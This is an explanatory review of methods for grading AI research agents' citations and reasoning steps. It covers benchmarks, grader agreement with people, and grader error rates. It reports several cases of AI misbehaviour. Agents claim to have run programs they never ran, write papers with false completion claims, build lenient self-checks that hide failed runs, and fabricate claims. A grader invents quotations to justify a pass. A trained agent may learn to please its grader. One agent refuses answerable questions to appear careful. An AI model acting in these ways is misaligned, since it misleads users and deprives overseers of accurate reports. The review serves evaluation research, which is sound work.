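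A page can also change between the agent's visit and the grader's. If a statistics office replaces last month's table in that time, a claim that accurately reported the old table will fail. A correction to a page can make a claim pass even though the version the agent read didn't support it. When the trajectory contains the text the agent retrieved, evaluators can avoid both errors by grading against that copy.

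Evaluators can also give the grader a separate verdict for sources it cannot check. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, a set of automated measures for research reports, use five verdicts: supported, partially supported, neutral, contradicted and unverifiable. Their faithfulness score leaves out the unverifiable claims:

Faithfulness = (supported + ½ × partially supported) ÷ (supported + partially supported + neutral + contradicted)

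Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, of which 60 are supported, 10 partially supported, 10 neutral, 5 contradicted and 15 unverifiable. If partial support earns half credit and unverifiable claims are excluded, the report scores 65 ÷ 85, or 76%. If only full support earns credit and every other claim counts as a failure, it scores 60%. Excluding unverifiable claims lets an agent avoid scrutiny by citing pages that graders cannot open, so evaluators should report the number of excluded claims alongside the score.

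If a grader has no verdict for sources it couldn't check, a failed search can look like a bad citation. *CiteAudit* (2026) tries to distinguish the two when checking whether cited papers exist. One model assigns the tasks and another judges the citation using only the search results, which makes it easier to trace an error to the search or to the judgment. But the judging model can answer only "match" or "no match", so it will still reject a real paper that the search missed.

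### Two verdicts or three

A rubric must also handle claims that are only partly right. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders agree better with people when a "partially satisfied" verdict is available. The benchmark has 101 research tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The criteria apply to whole reports, for example whether a report on social media discusses at least five areas of society, so the results are only indirect evidence about claim–citation pairs.

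Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The grader's verdict counts as 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied and 0 for not satisfied. The score is

Score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

In one of their examples, three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and −4. The report satisfies the criterion worth 5, fails the one worth 3, and partially meets the negative one, which is for sweeping statements without citations. If the possible verdicts are "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", the report scores (5 + 0 − 2) ÷ 8, or 37.5%. If "partially satisfied" is counted as "not satisfied", the penalty disappears and the score rises to 62.5%. Using only two verdicts is therefore more lenient about a report's faults. It is also stricter about its merits, because a partially satisfied positive criterion gets no credit.

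Nine experts provided the human verdicts for 303 reports. Sharma and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with the experts' by calculating an F1 score for each type of verdict and averaging the scores, so that rare verdicts counted as much as common ones. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when there were two possible verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when partial credit was added as a third. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing better between reports.

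Part of this gap exists because random guessing is right more often with two verdicts than with three. If all verdicts were equally common, guessing would score 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, typical scores of 0.74 and 0.55 become roughly 0.5 and 0.3, so two verdicts still do better. Evaluators can collect all three verdicts and merge two of them afterwards, as Sharma and colleagues did. This preserves the difference between a page that supports half a claim and one that supports none of it.

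The wording of the criteria also affected the scores. Adding short examples to a criterion, such as the name of a relevant law, raised the two-verdict scores by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered them by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to what guessing would score. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning. If the people judged the original wording, the graders may have scored lower because they were answering different questions.

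### One overall score or many narrow checks

Some evaluators ask for a single rating of the whole report. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a rubric that described each score on the scale. The ratings agreed with people less than 60% of the time. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Wang and colleagues put agreement on a 1-to-5 scale at under 50%. The graders gave shallow reasons, such as that the report was well written overall, and once they judged a report good, they rarely checked it for individual errors.

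Wang and colleagues replaced the single rating with DeepEval, a suite of six narrower measures. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade separately, and for most measures the suite averages their scores. For some measures they answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether every entry in the reference list has a citation in the text. For others they list individual faults, and a fixed table converts the number of faults into a score. No faults give 100, one or two give 90, and 18 or more give 10. The agreement rates were much higher:

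| Measure | Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the question | Checklist | 100.0% |
| Presentation | Checklist | 98.3% |
| Depth of analysis | Comparing two reports | 92.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Checking each link and its claims | 87.1% |
| Missing or mismatched citations | Listing faults | 85.9% |
| Consistency | Listing faults | 82.0% |

The 98.3% rate for presentation and the 100% rate for coverage overstate how well the graders matched people. For presentation, a human expert answered 300 checklist questions, then read the graders' answers and reasons and chose the answers they preferred. The 98.3% counts every case in which the expert preferred GPT-5's or Gemini's answer. But when the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the expert. Gemini alone reached 95.0% and GPT-5 alone 85.0%. The coverage rate comes from the same procedure with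 72 questions.

People reviewed 128 consistency faults and 128 citation faults that the graders had reported, and accepted 82.0% and 85.9% of them, respectively. These percentages reflect false alarms but not missed faults, so a grader that reported one real fault and missed twenty would score 100%. Wang and colleagues do not explain in the slides how they obtained the 87.1% for citation accuracy. Narrow checks probably help, because they force the grader to look at details, but these figures do not measure how much.

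To check citation accuracy, DeepEval groups all the claims that cite the same link. If the link is dead, or if the page's title or first few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) are off topic, it records one error and stops. Otherwise it checks each claim against the page. This saves money by avoiding many unnecessary checks, but if DeepEval wrongly judges a page off topic, it checks none of the claims that cite it.

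The resulting error counts mix units. A dead link counts as one error however many claims depend on it, while a claim with five citations counts as five errors if none of the pages supports it. An agent that attaches several citations to every claim can therefore accumulate support errors much faster than one that cites sparingly. On market-analysis tasks, reports by the open-source agent Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, averaged 68.4 support errors, 11.9 dead links and 11.6 irrelevant links.

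### Beyond a yes-or-no test of support

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that a citation's quality depends on more than whether the page supports the sentence. In their example, a science-fiction film script supports a statement about inertia, but a physics book would be a more credible source. A grader that sees only the cited page cannot tell whether the agent had retrieved a better one. A page that supports only half a sentence may also be the best source available, but a yes-or-no test scores it the same as a page that supports none of it.

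Some sentences in an answer do not come directly from any source. An answer may restate the user's question, or use figures it gave earlier to calculate the calories in an Oreo without its filling. Xu and colleagues had people label a set of answers, in which 9.3% of statements followed from earlier statements in the answer and 3.1% came from the model's own knowledge. A grader given only a single page, without the earlier steps, may fail a sound calculation.

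Their own grader, GPT-4o, therefore receives the user's question, the full answer and all the passages the system retrieved. It first sets aside statements that do not draw on those passages. For each remaining statement, it lists edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading source or adding a more credible one. It then rates the citations from 1 to 5. The final score combines this rating with a second one calculated from the edits, using weights fitted to human ratings.

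On individual statements, the combined score had a correlation of 0.731 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The best older measure, which also used GPT-4o, reached 0.607, and one based on the older T5-XXL model reached 0.409. GPT-4o did much worse when asked for a rating without first listing edits. The human ratings were fairly consistent with each other, at 0.774 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

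The comparison gives Xu and colleagues' method an advantage, because people rated the citations under guidelines written for it. Those guidelines covered redundancy and source credibility, which the older measures did not try to assess. The result shows that GPT-4o can follow the guidelines fairly well, but it does not show that yes-or-no graders are worse at finding unsupported claims. If the film script states the fact about inertia, the claim passes the "according to" test, which is the correct verdict for faithfulness.

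A 1-to-5 scale worked here but failed in *LiveResearchBench*, even though the latter used newer graders. The two results are not directly comparable, since a grader's ratings can correlate well with people's without matching them exactly. Xu and colleagues also gave their grader a much smaller task. It rated the citations for one statement at a time and had to list specific problems before choosing a number.

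### Graders that search for themselves

Ben Avraham and colleagues go further and let the grader search the web. They argue that an evaluator needs much the same abilities as the agent it evaluates, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a well-cited report is wrong or out of date. Besides the faithfulness score, *DREAM* therefore has a separate measure of factuality that ignores the report's citations:

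1. A language model extracts the report's 30 most important factual claims.
2. It writes neutral search queries for each. To check a claim that inflation fell to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate and leaves out the 2%, which could bias the results towards pages that repeat the claim.
3. It goes through the search results twice, once for evidence that supports the claim and once for evidence against it.
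4. It weighs both sets of evidence and decides whether the claim is supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

*DREAM* tests this measure on 15 specially written pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a false one on the same subject, both with citations that supported them. One false claim was that cracking your knuckles can increase the risk of arthritis. As more of the true claims were replaced with false ones, the score from *DeepResearch Bench*'s citation checker stayed close to 100%, while *DREAM*'s factuality score, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, fell almost in line with the share of true claims.

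The citation checker worked correctly, since the false claims accurately reflected their sources. The test was also easy for a grader that searches, because many of the false claims were familiar myths, such as a flat Earth, that many websites refute. At least one pair of claims is debatable. The false version puts the illegal share of bitcoin transactions at about 46%, while the true version puts the illegal share of all cryptocurrency volume below 1%. These are different quantities, so the second figure does not refute the first. Zhu and colleagues misled research agents with planted documents, and similar pages could also mislead a grader that searches the same web.

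Searching also helps *DREAM* keep its rubrics current, because an agent looks up recent facts on each question and turns them into a checklist for the report. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested this on 20 fast-changing subjects, such as the deadline for selling TikTok's US business. Reports written with information up to December 2025 averaged 79 out of 100 on the checklist, compared with 45 for information up to January 2025 and 22 for January 2024. *DeepResearch Bench*'s comprehensiveness score, whose criteria come from a model that cannot search, was 50 for both of the more recent sets and 45 for the oldest.

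Human annotators gave these checklists an average of 0.92 out of 1 for relevance, clarity and how easy each item was to verify. Without web search, the average was 0.83. But the annotators rated only the questions, not the grader's answers, so there is no measure of how often *DREAM*'s verdicts agree with people's.

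## Scoring the steps of the research as well as the report

A report can cite every source accurately and still come from poor research, so some evaluators also grade the agent's plans, searches and notes.

### What a final report can hide

Suppose an agent reads the Bergen article, in which naps did not reduce the nurses' errors, but writes in its notes that they cut errors by 30%. It then searches for hospitals that introduced naps to reduce errors, finds three and describes them accurately in its report. Every citation passes, but because of the false note, the agent never checks whether naps reduce errors, and the report does not mention the Bergen trial.

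An agent can also find the right page and overlook what it contains. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Search-R1, a small model trained to answer questions by searching. The model was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held, and it retrieved a page that names Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs. It wrote that there was no information about her husband, repeated its search and answered "partner", which was Walter's position.

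Some agents report work they never did. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gritta, Paul and colleagues wrote checklists of required steps for 20 research tasks and tested agents running on three OpenAI models from 2025. One task was to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a certain race. The o3-mini agent never looked up the race calendar, picked the wrong race and reported running a program that it never ran to do the sum. The GPT-4.1-mini agent earned 97% on the checklist but got the answer wrong. The GPT-4.1 agent got the right answer but lost points for adding the numbers without running a program.

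A log of tool calls shows whether a program ran, so Gritta and colleagues gave their grader, GPT-4.1, the whole trajectory. However, checklists can penalize an agent for taking a different but sound route.

### Papers that do not match the experiments

The same problem occurs on a larger scale when agents run scientific experiments. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The agents had to run experiments, write a paper and hand in their code and logs. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times. A paper passed the integrity review only if it met every integrity criterion in at least three of the four gradings.

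Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. These were the most common faults, and many papers had more than one:

- **The paper did not match the code:** 90 papers
- **Reported numbers contradicted the evidence:** 85 papers
- **The paper falsely claimed completed work:** 68 papers

The 21 papers that passed came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). The standard was strict, since each paper had to meet all of its roughly 18 criteria. But 104 papers would still have failed if meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough.

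One agent, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings, but its launch program included them in only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that same program. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, so the agent missed that four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

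Most of the unsupported numbers in these papers were probably not invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 256 reported numbers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper gave 0.1000 as the result for a model component. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. Even a number missing from the files may come from a real experiment whose output the agent did not save.

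Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files is therefore not enough, because such a check accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the result files. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too.

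The pass rate also depends on the grader. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. Both graders ranked OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight agents in the same order, so the order probably does not come from a bias in GPT-6 Astra towards OpenAI's models. Lee and colleagues also compared their grader with the judgments of scientists, but the scientists assessed the papers' aims, weaknesses and quality and did not check the numbers against the logs.

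### Splitting a trajectory into actions and claims

An agent that only searches the web leaves no experiment logs, so evaluators have to compare its notes with the pages it retrieved. Zhan and colleagues do this in DeepHalluBench, a benchmark of 100 research questions. They treat a trajectory as a loop of planning, searching and summarizing, with the final report as the last summary. They grade the actions in the plans and the claims in the summaries, but not the search engine, because it is outside the agent.

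A language model splits the text into single actions and claims. For example, it would divide "The Bergen trial found fewer errors, so I will look for hospitals that introduced naps" into a claim about the trial and an action, "Search for hospitals that introduced naps". Splitting the text also helps with grading, because graders detect more faults when given one step at a time. The model also splits the user's question into separate restrictions, such as "full-time" in a request for job openings.

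Its instructions tell it to leave out speculative statements containing words such as "may" or "likely". If the agent had written "naps likely cut errors", the note would go unchecked, although it could lead to the same misguided search.

### Checking each claim in two rounds

The first round looks for support where it ought to be:

1. **Choose the evidence.** For a claim in the report, this is the pages cited for it. For a claim in the agent's notes, it is everything the agent has retrieved.
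2. **Find the best passages.** Software cuts the pages into passages of 15 sentences and picks up to five that are most relevant to the claim.
3. **Compare.** A small model trained to recognize when one text follows from another passes the claim if it is more than 99% confident. Otherwise a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides.

In the second round, the grader sorts the claims that failed. For each failed claim in the report that has a citation, it searches all the other pages the agent retrieved. If one of them supports the claim, the error is a misattribution. If none does, Zhan and colleagues call it a fabrication, though the claim may still be true, for instance if the model reproduced a fact from its training data.

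For a claim in the notes, the grader looks instead at up to ten similar claims that passed earlier. The note passes if it follows from them, is a reasonable next step or is common knowledge. Otherwise it is also a fabrication. The grounding error rate combines the two kinds of error:

Grounding error rate = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims

DeepSeek-V3.2 is instructed to choose "support" when a case is ambiguous. Onweller and colleagues' grader did the opposite, so the two sets of error rates are not comparable.

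### Following an error from step to step

To measure how errors spread, the grader reviews each action along with the user's question, the earlier actions and the most relevant earlier findings. It flags actions that look sensible but rest on an unsupported claim:

Propagation rate = actions that rest on an earlier unsupported claim ÷ all actions

In the nap example, the search for hospitals would count. If three of the agent's 50 actions rested on the false note, the rate would be 6%. The formula leaves out new claims that follow from the false note. Those count as further fabrications, so one early misreading can raise the grounding error rate many times over.

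Zhan and colleagues also traced chains of errors for the three agents whose logs were detailed enough. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the trajectory. This suggests that catching errors early would help, but the evidence is indirect. The method links two false claims if the second follows logically from the first, even though the agent might have taken both from the same misread page.

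### Measuring the evidence an agent ignored

DeepHalluBench also scores whether agents use what they find. Software groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. A group counts as used if any of its passages supported one of the agent's claims. Each ignored group earns a penalty:

Penalty = (passages in the group × lower-ranked groups the agent used) ÷ the group's rank

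Suppose there are four groups of three passages each, and the agent uses only the second and fourth. The penalty is 3 × 2 ÷ 1 = 6 for ignoring the first group and 3 × 1 ÷ 3 = 1 for ignoring the third, for a total of 7. The software divides this by roughly the worst possible total for the same number of ignored groups, which here is 9, for ignoring the top two. The score is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%.

If the agent had ignored only the first group, its penalty would have been 9 out of a possible 9, or 100%. An agent can therefore score worse for missing one group than for missing two. The measure shows whether an agent overlooked better evidence than it used, but not how much it overlooked. It also penalizes an agent for reading a relevant but unreliable page and rightly leaving it out.

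Zhan and colleagues found that agents ignored 84% of small groups of passages and 74% of large ones, even among the most relevant quarter. They conclude that agents prefer information repeated in many passages. But the definition of "used" could produce the same pattern, because a larger group has more chances to match a claim. If every passage had a 10% chance of matching, agents would ignore 90% of single-passage groups and 73% of three-passage groups even if they had no preference for repetition.

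### Results for six agents

The paper cites 2025 descriptions of all six agents, so newer versions may do better. Lower is better in every column:

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Ignored-evidence score | User's restrictions neglected | Propagation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.6% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
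| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 39.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 23.5% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 48.1% | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 9.9% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Perplexity fabricated least and OpenAI fabricated nearly 50% more, but both had a total grounding error rate of about 22%, as did Gemini. Propagation was rare: Gemini's rate of 1.1% comes to fewer than two actions per trajectory, based on the average of 155 actions in the human check. But one misguided search early on can do more damage than many small slips, which the rate does not reflect.

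An agent can also appear careful by refusing to answer. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of the 25 unanswerable questions, but it failed all 25 answerable questions of the same short-answer type. Gemini answered 12% of the answerable ones correctly and rejected none of the unanswerable ones.

These rates do not describe ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on about 320 questions, kept the 75 with the worst scores, and added the 25 impossible ones. The grader produced those scores, so this selection probably also favored questions where it tends to find errors that aren't there.

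### How people checked the grader

Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science labeled 20 trajectories, about 8,800 units in all, from questions outside the benchmark. They worked independently, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), then settled every disagreement by discussion. Zhan and colleagues used the agreed labels to improve the grader's instructions, and repeated the process for a total of three rounds. The share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to about 46% and then to about 4%.

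The final 4% is not a fair estimate of the grader's error rate. The annotators appear to have reviewed the same 20 trajectories in every round, so by the third round the grader had instructions written to fix its mistakes on those cases. It could do much worse on new trajectories. The first-round figure of 71% does not have this problem, but it describes a version of the grader that Zhan and colleagues then replaced.

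The labels were still useful for finding faults in the grader, but to test the finished version, the researchers needed trajectories that had played no part in the revisions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested their number-checking program on new papers, which they drew after fixing its rules. People could trace 27 of the 29 numbers the program certified in that set.

The check has other weaknesses. A pass through all the units took 25 to 50 hours, or only 10 to 20 seconds per unit, far less than Rashkin and colleagues' annotators needed for even a short answer. The annotators recorded discrepancies in the grader's output, so they had probably seen its verdicts, which may have made them agree more with the grader and with each other. The final error rate of 4% is also hard to reconcile with Zhan and colleagues' rating of the finished grader as "clean", which allows at most five minor discrepancies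 per trajectory. At that rate, 440 units would contain about 18 errors.

The annotators did not check whether the retrieved pages supported the claims. Zhan and colleagues tested the grader's judgments of support on two existing fact-checking datasets, where it was right on 95.2% of claims about Wikipedia articles and 87.3% of scientific claims. Those claims do not come from research agents' notes, so the accuracy of DeepHalluBench's grounding error rates is unknown.

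### From evidence to reasoning to answer

Zhou and colleagues score the links between steps. They study small search models whose output alternates between written reasoning, search queries and retrieved text, and ends in a short answer. They measure three links:

- **Reasoning to search:** Does the query follow from the reasoning before it? A model trained to recognize when one text follows from another decides, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second grader.
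- **Evidence to reasoning:** Does the reasoning make proper use of the text just retrieved? Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers yes or no.
- **Reasoning to answer:** Does the answer follow from the last piece of reasoning? Software checks whether the words of the answer appear there.

The second link was often weak. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages, Search-R1's reasoning passed only 56% of the time. The grader's instructions are also looser than the definition. They require only that the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that discusses a page but misreads it could pass. The test for the third link is also crude, because it fails a paraphrase and passes an answer that the model mentioned only to reject it.

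Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too slow and expensive to use during training, so Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller grader, based on Qwen2.5-14B, to imitate its verdicts on the second link. One of the researchers labeled 100 examples to test the smaller grader. It agreed with 91 of the labels (kappa 0.82), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 85 (kappa 0.70). Nobody else labeled the examples, so these figures partly reflect one person's reading of the criterion.

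They then trained Search-R1 with a reward for correct answers and much smaller rewards for the second and third links. They left out the first because it was already strong. These are the averages over seven sets of questions, compared with two earlier versions of Search-R1:

| What the training rewarded | Correct answers | Evidence to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
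| Answer and output format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Answer and evidence-to-reasoning link | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Answer and reasoning-to-answer link | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Answer and both links | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The second row shows that answer accuracy reveals little about the steps. Rewarding the output format left accuracy almost unchanged, but the model often went straight to its next query without discussing what it had found. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

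The gains in the last three rows are less certain. The same small grader rewarded the second link and scored it afterwards, so part of the improvement may come from the agent learning what that grader accepts. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded this link from the start of training. Its score rose to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They avoided this by rewarding only correct answers at first and then phasing in the other rewards.

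Accuracy, which does not depend on the grader, rose by 1.6 points when training rewarded the second link. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gain to better reasoning, but the results on individual question sets do not fit that explanation well. The set with the largest gain in accuracy (4.2 points) had the smallest gain on the evidence-to-reasoning link (0.5 points), and the set with the smallest gain in accuracy (0.4 points) had the largest gain on the link (17.1 points). The extra reward may have helped in some other way.

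### What the logs leave out

Step-level scores depend on what the log includes. Zhan and colleagues compared their rebuilt trajectories with the web pages they were taken from, but this confirms only that the trajectories match what the company displayed. Grok's interface shows no plans, so two of Grok's cells in the results table are empty. A supported claim can look like a fabrication if the interface leaves out a page that the agent read. An agent also escapes the penalty for a false note that the interface leaves out, so a company that shows more of its agent's work may get a worse score.

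Even a complete log contains only what the model wrote. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. A model might remember an answer from training, run a search anyway, and then write reasoning that leads from the results to the answer. All three of Zhou and colleagues' links could then pass even though the search did not influence the answer.

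Other researchers test for this by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In the nap example, an evaluator could correct the false note and let the agent continue. If the agent still searched for hospitals that had introduced naps to reduce errors, the note was probably not the reason for the search. This test requires control over the agent mid-run, which outside evaluators seldom have with commercial systems.

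## How often graders misjudge a single claim against its source

Citation recall, grounding error rates and most other scores combine verdicts on single claims, so if the grader often gets these verdicts wrong, the scores will usually be wrong too. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung and colleagues measured such errors in mid-2026 by giving eight graders a report with planted mistakes.

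### A report with planted errors

The report covered 25 unrelated topics, from calculus to beekeeping. Leung and colleagues altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect or linking to a page on another subject. They extracted 624 claim–citation pairs using the pipeline of Onweller and colleagues. Each pair needed one verdict on relevance and one on factual support, for a total of 1,248 verdicts.

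Six models voted on the gold labels, and a person then reviewed all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 disputed ones. By the final labels, 79% of the sources were relevant to their claims, but only 18% (115 of 624) supported them.

These are the graders' scores. The prices are multiples of the cheapest grader's price, as of June 2026:

| Grader | Price | Relevance: F1 (kappa) | Support: F1 (kappa) |
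|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 (0.551) | 0.750 (0.701) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 (0.322) | 0.726 (0.675) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 (0.463) | 0.670 (0.615) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.746 (0.343) | 0.708 (0.632) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 0.888 (0.542) | 0.671 (0.580) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.908 (0.636) | 0.710 (0.649) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 0.823 (0.461) | 0.724 (0.653) |
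| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 (0.523) | 0.649 (0.590) |

More expensive graders were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance at a small fraction of Opus's price. On support, the two most expensive graders scored highest, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came close to both.

Leung and colleagues go too far in concluding that the graders are statistically indistinguishable on support because the 95% confidence intervals of their F1 scores all overlap. The graders judged the same pairs, so their errors can be compared directly. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini made 92 errors on support and Opus made 52. If the two were equally accurate and the pairs independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests, even if they never erred on the same pair.

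### A relevance criterion that also asks about support

All eight graders were too strict on relevance. They passed between 43% and 72% of the sources, compared with 79% in the gold labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest. Judging by its scores, it failed about 228 of the 495 relevant sources and passed about one of the 129 irrelevant ones.

The wording of the relevance criterion probably explains much of this. It covers both whether the page is on the same topic as the claim and whether the page provides information that supports the claim. For the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, for instance, the gold labels mark the cited page as relevant but not supporting. A grader that gives weight to the second part of the relevance criterion will fail the page on both relevance and support.

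One mistake then lowers two scores, and an evaluator can't tell whether an agent linked to the wrong page or misread the right one. Leung and colleagues suggest separating the criteria more clearly, for example by limiting the relevance criterion to the topic.

### False passes and false fails

The F1 and kappa scores, together with the numbers of supported and unsupported pairs, are enough to reconstruct each grader's errors on support:

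| Grader | False passes (of 509) | False fails (of 115) | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 21 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53 | 23 | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 49 | 22 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 | 38 | 5% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 37 | 3% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 42 | 3% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 54 | 2% | 47% |
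| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 52 | 2% | 45% |

All eight graders rejected supported claims at a higher rate than they passed unsupported ones, which fits Leung and colleagues' claim that the main problem is graders rejecting good citations. But only five made more false fails than false passes. The other three, listed first in the table, made more than twice as many false passes as false fails, because the test contained so many unsupported claims. Of the 165 claims GPT-5.4-mini passed, 71 (43%) were unsupported.

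Most real reports have a higher share of supported claims, which makes false fails more important. Suppose that 800 of a report's 1,000 claims are supported, a true support rate of 80%, and that the graders' error rates stay the same. GPT-5.4-mini would wrongly fail 146 supported claims and wrongly pass 28 unsupported ones, giving a support rate of 68%. GPT-OSS-120B would wrongly fail 376 and wrongly pass 5, giving 43%.

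### Which planted errors slipped through

On average, the graders rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes. These were wrong attribution (crediting a finding to the wrong person or organization), minimization (understating a number or an effect) and partial truth (mixing true and false details). In the night nurse example, a minimized claim might be that naps cut errors by 10% when the source gives 30%. The graders rejected nearly all the negations, which state the opposite of the truth.

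They also caught nearly all cases of "semantic drift", in which the meaning shifts only slightly. This is surprising, and the edits may have been more obvious than intended. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) first tried having a language model plant subtle errors in legal texts, but gave up because the model often changed unrelated text or introduced other defects.

### How far to trust the test

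All 624 pairs come from a single document, so the results could be quite different for other reports. The gold labels are another weakness because they began as model votes. Two of the voting models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also graders. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on support.

Leung and colleagues point to the disputed cases, which a person decided, as a more independent comparison. GPT-5-mini still led on relevance in those cases, but on support Opus's F1 fell from 0.750 to 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.671 to 0.780. Part of Opus's lead on support may therefore come from pairs on which all the voting models, including Opus, agreed. But F1 also depends on the share of supported claims, which may have been higher among the disputed cases.

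The low share of supported claims is also odd. If 60% of the pairs contained altered claims, about 250 did not, yet only 115 pairs have a gold label of supported. More than half of the unaltered claims must therefore have been labeled as not supported. Either the original report was poorly sourced, or the labels are too strict. If the labels are too strict, some of the false passes in the table were correct verdicts.

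### The same models can be too lenient

Verma tested 14 model configurations on citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Each model saw a passage and the text of the cited page, and decided whether the citation was "on point". To create bad citations, Verma replaced the correct source in one of three ways. These are the results for court opinions:

- **A page from an unrelated case:** the models caught 95% to 100%.
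- **A page from another case cited in the same document:** they caught 74% to 93%.
- **A different page of the correct case:** they caught 37% to 61%.

Four models took part in both Verma's test and that of Leung and colleagues. Their errors ran in opposite directions:

| Grader | Planted errors: false pass rate | Planted errors: false fail rate | Wrong page: false pass rate | Court opinions: false fail rate |
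|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 37% | 56% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 45% | 44% | 11% |

A model's error rates depend on the claims, the sources and the instructions, so calling it a strict or lenient grader in general makes little sense. A wrong page from the right case usually covers the same dispute in the same legal vocabulary, and the models often treated this overlap as support.

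In one example, GPT-5 had to check a quotation about reading statements in context, but the source had been replaced with a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 passed the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that was not there. Its explanations contained made-up wording like this for about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it missed, so a reviewer who reads only the explanation could be misled. In 92% of the missed citations that included a word-for-word quotation, the quotation was not on the page, and a simple text search would have caught the error.

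The false pass rates may be somewhat too high, because a substituted page can happen to support the claim. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

### Stricter instructions or longer reasoning

Verma then told the models to check that the page itself supports the claim and contains any quoted words, and gave them an example of a wrong page. On court opinions, GPT-4.1's false pass rate for wrong pages fell from 62% to 34%, but its false fail rate rose from 11% to 23%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, false passes fell from 41% to 22% and false fails rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6's false passes fell from 64% to 49%, while its false fails rose by only one percentage point.

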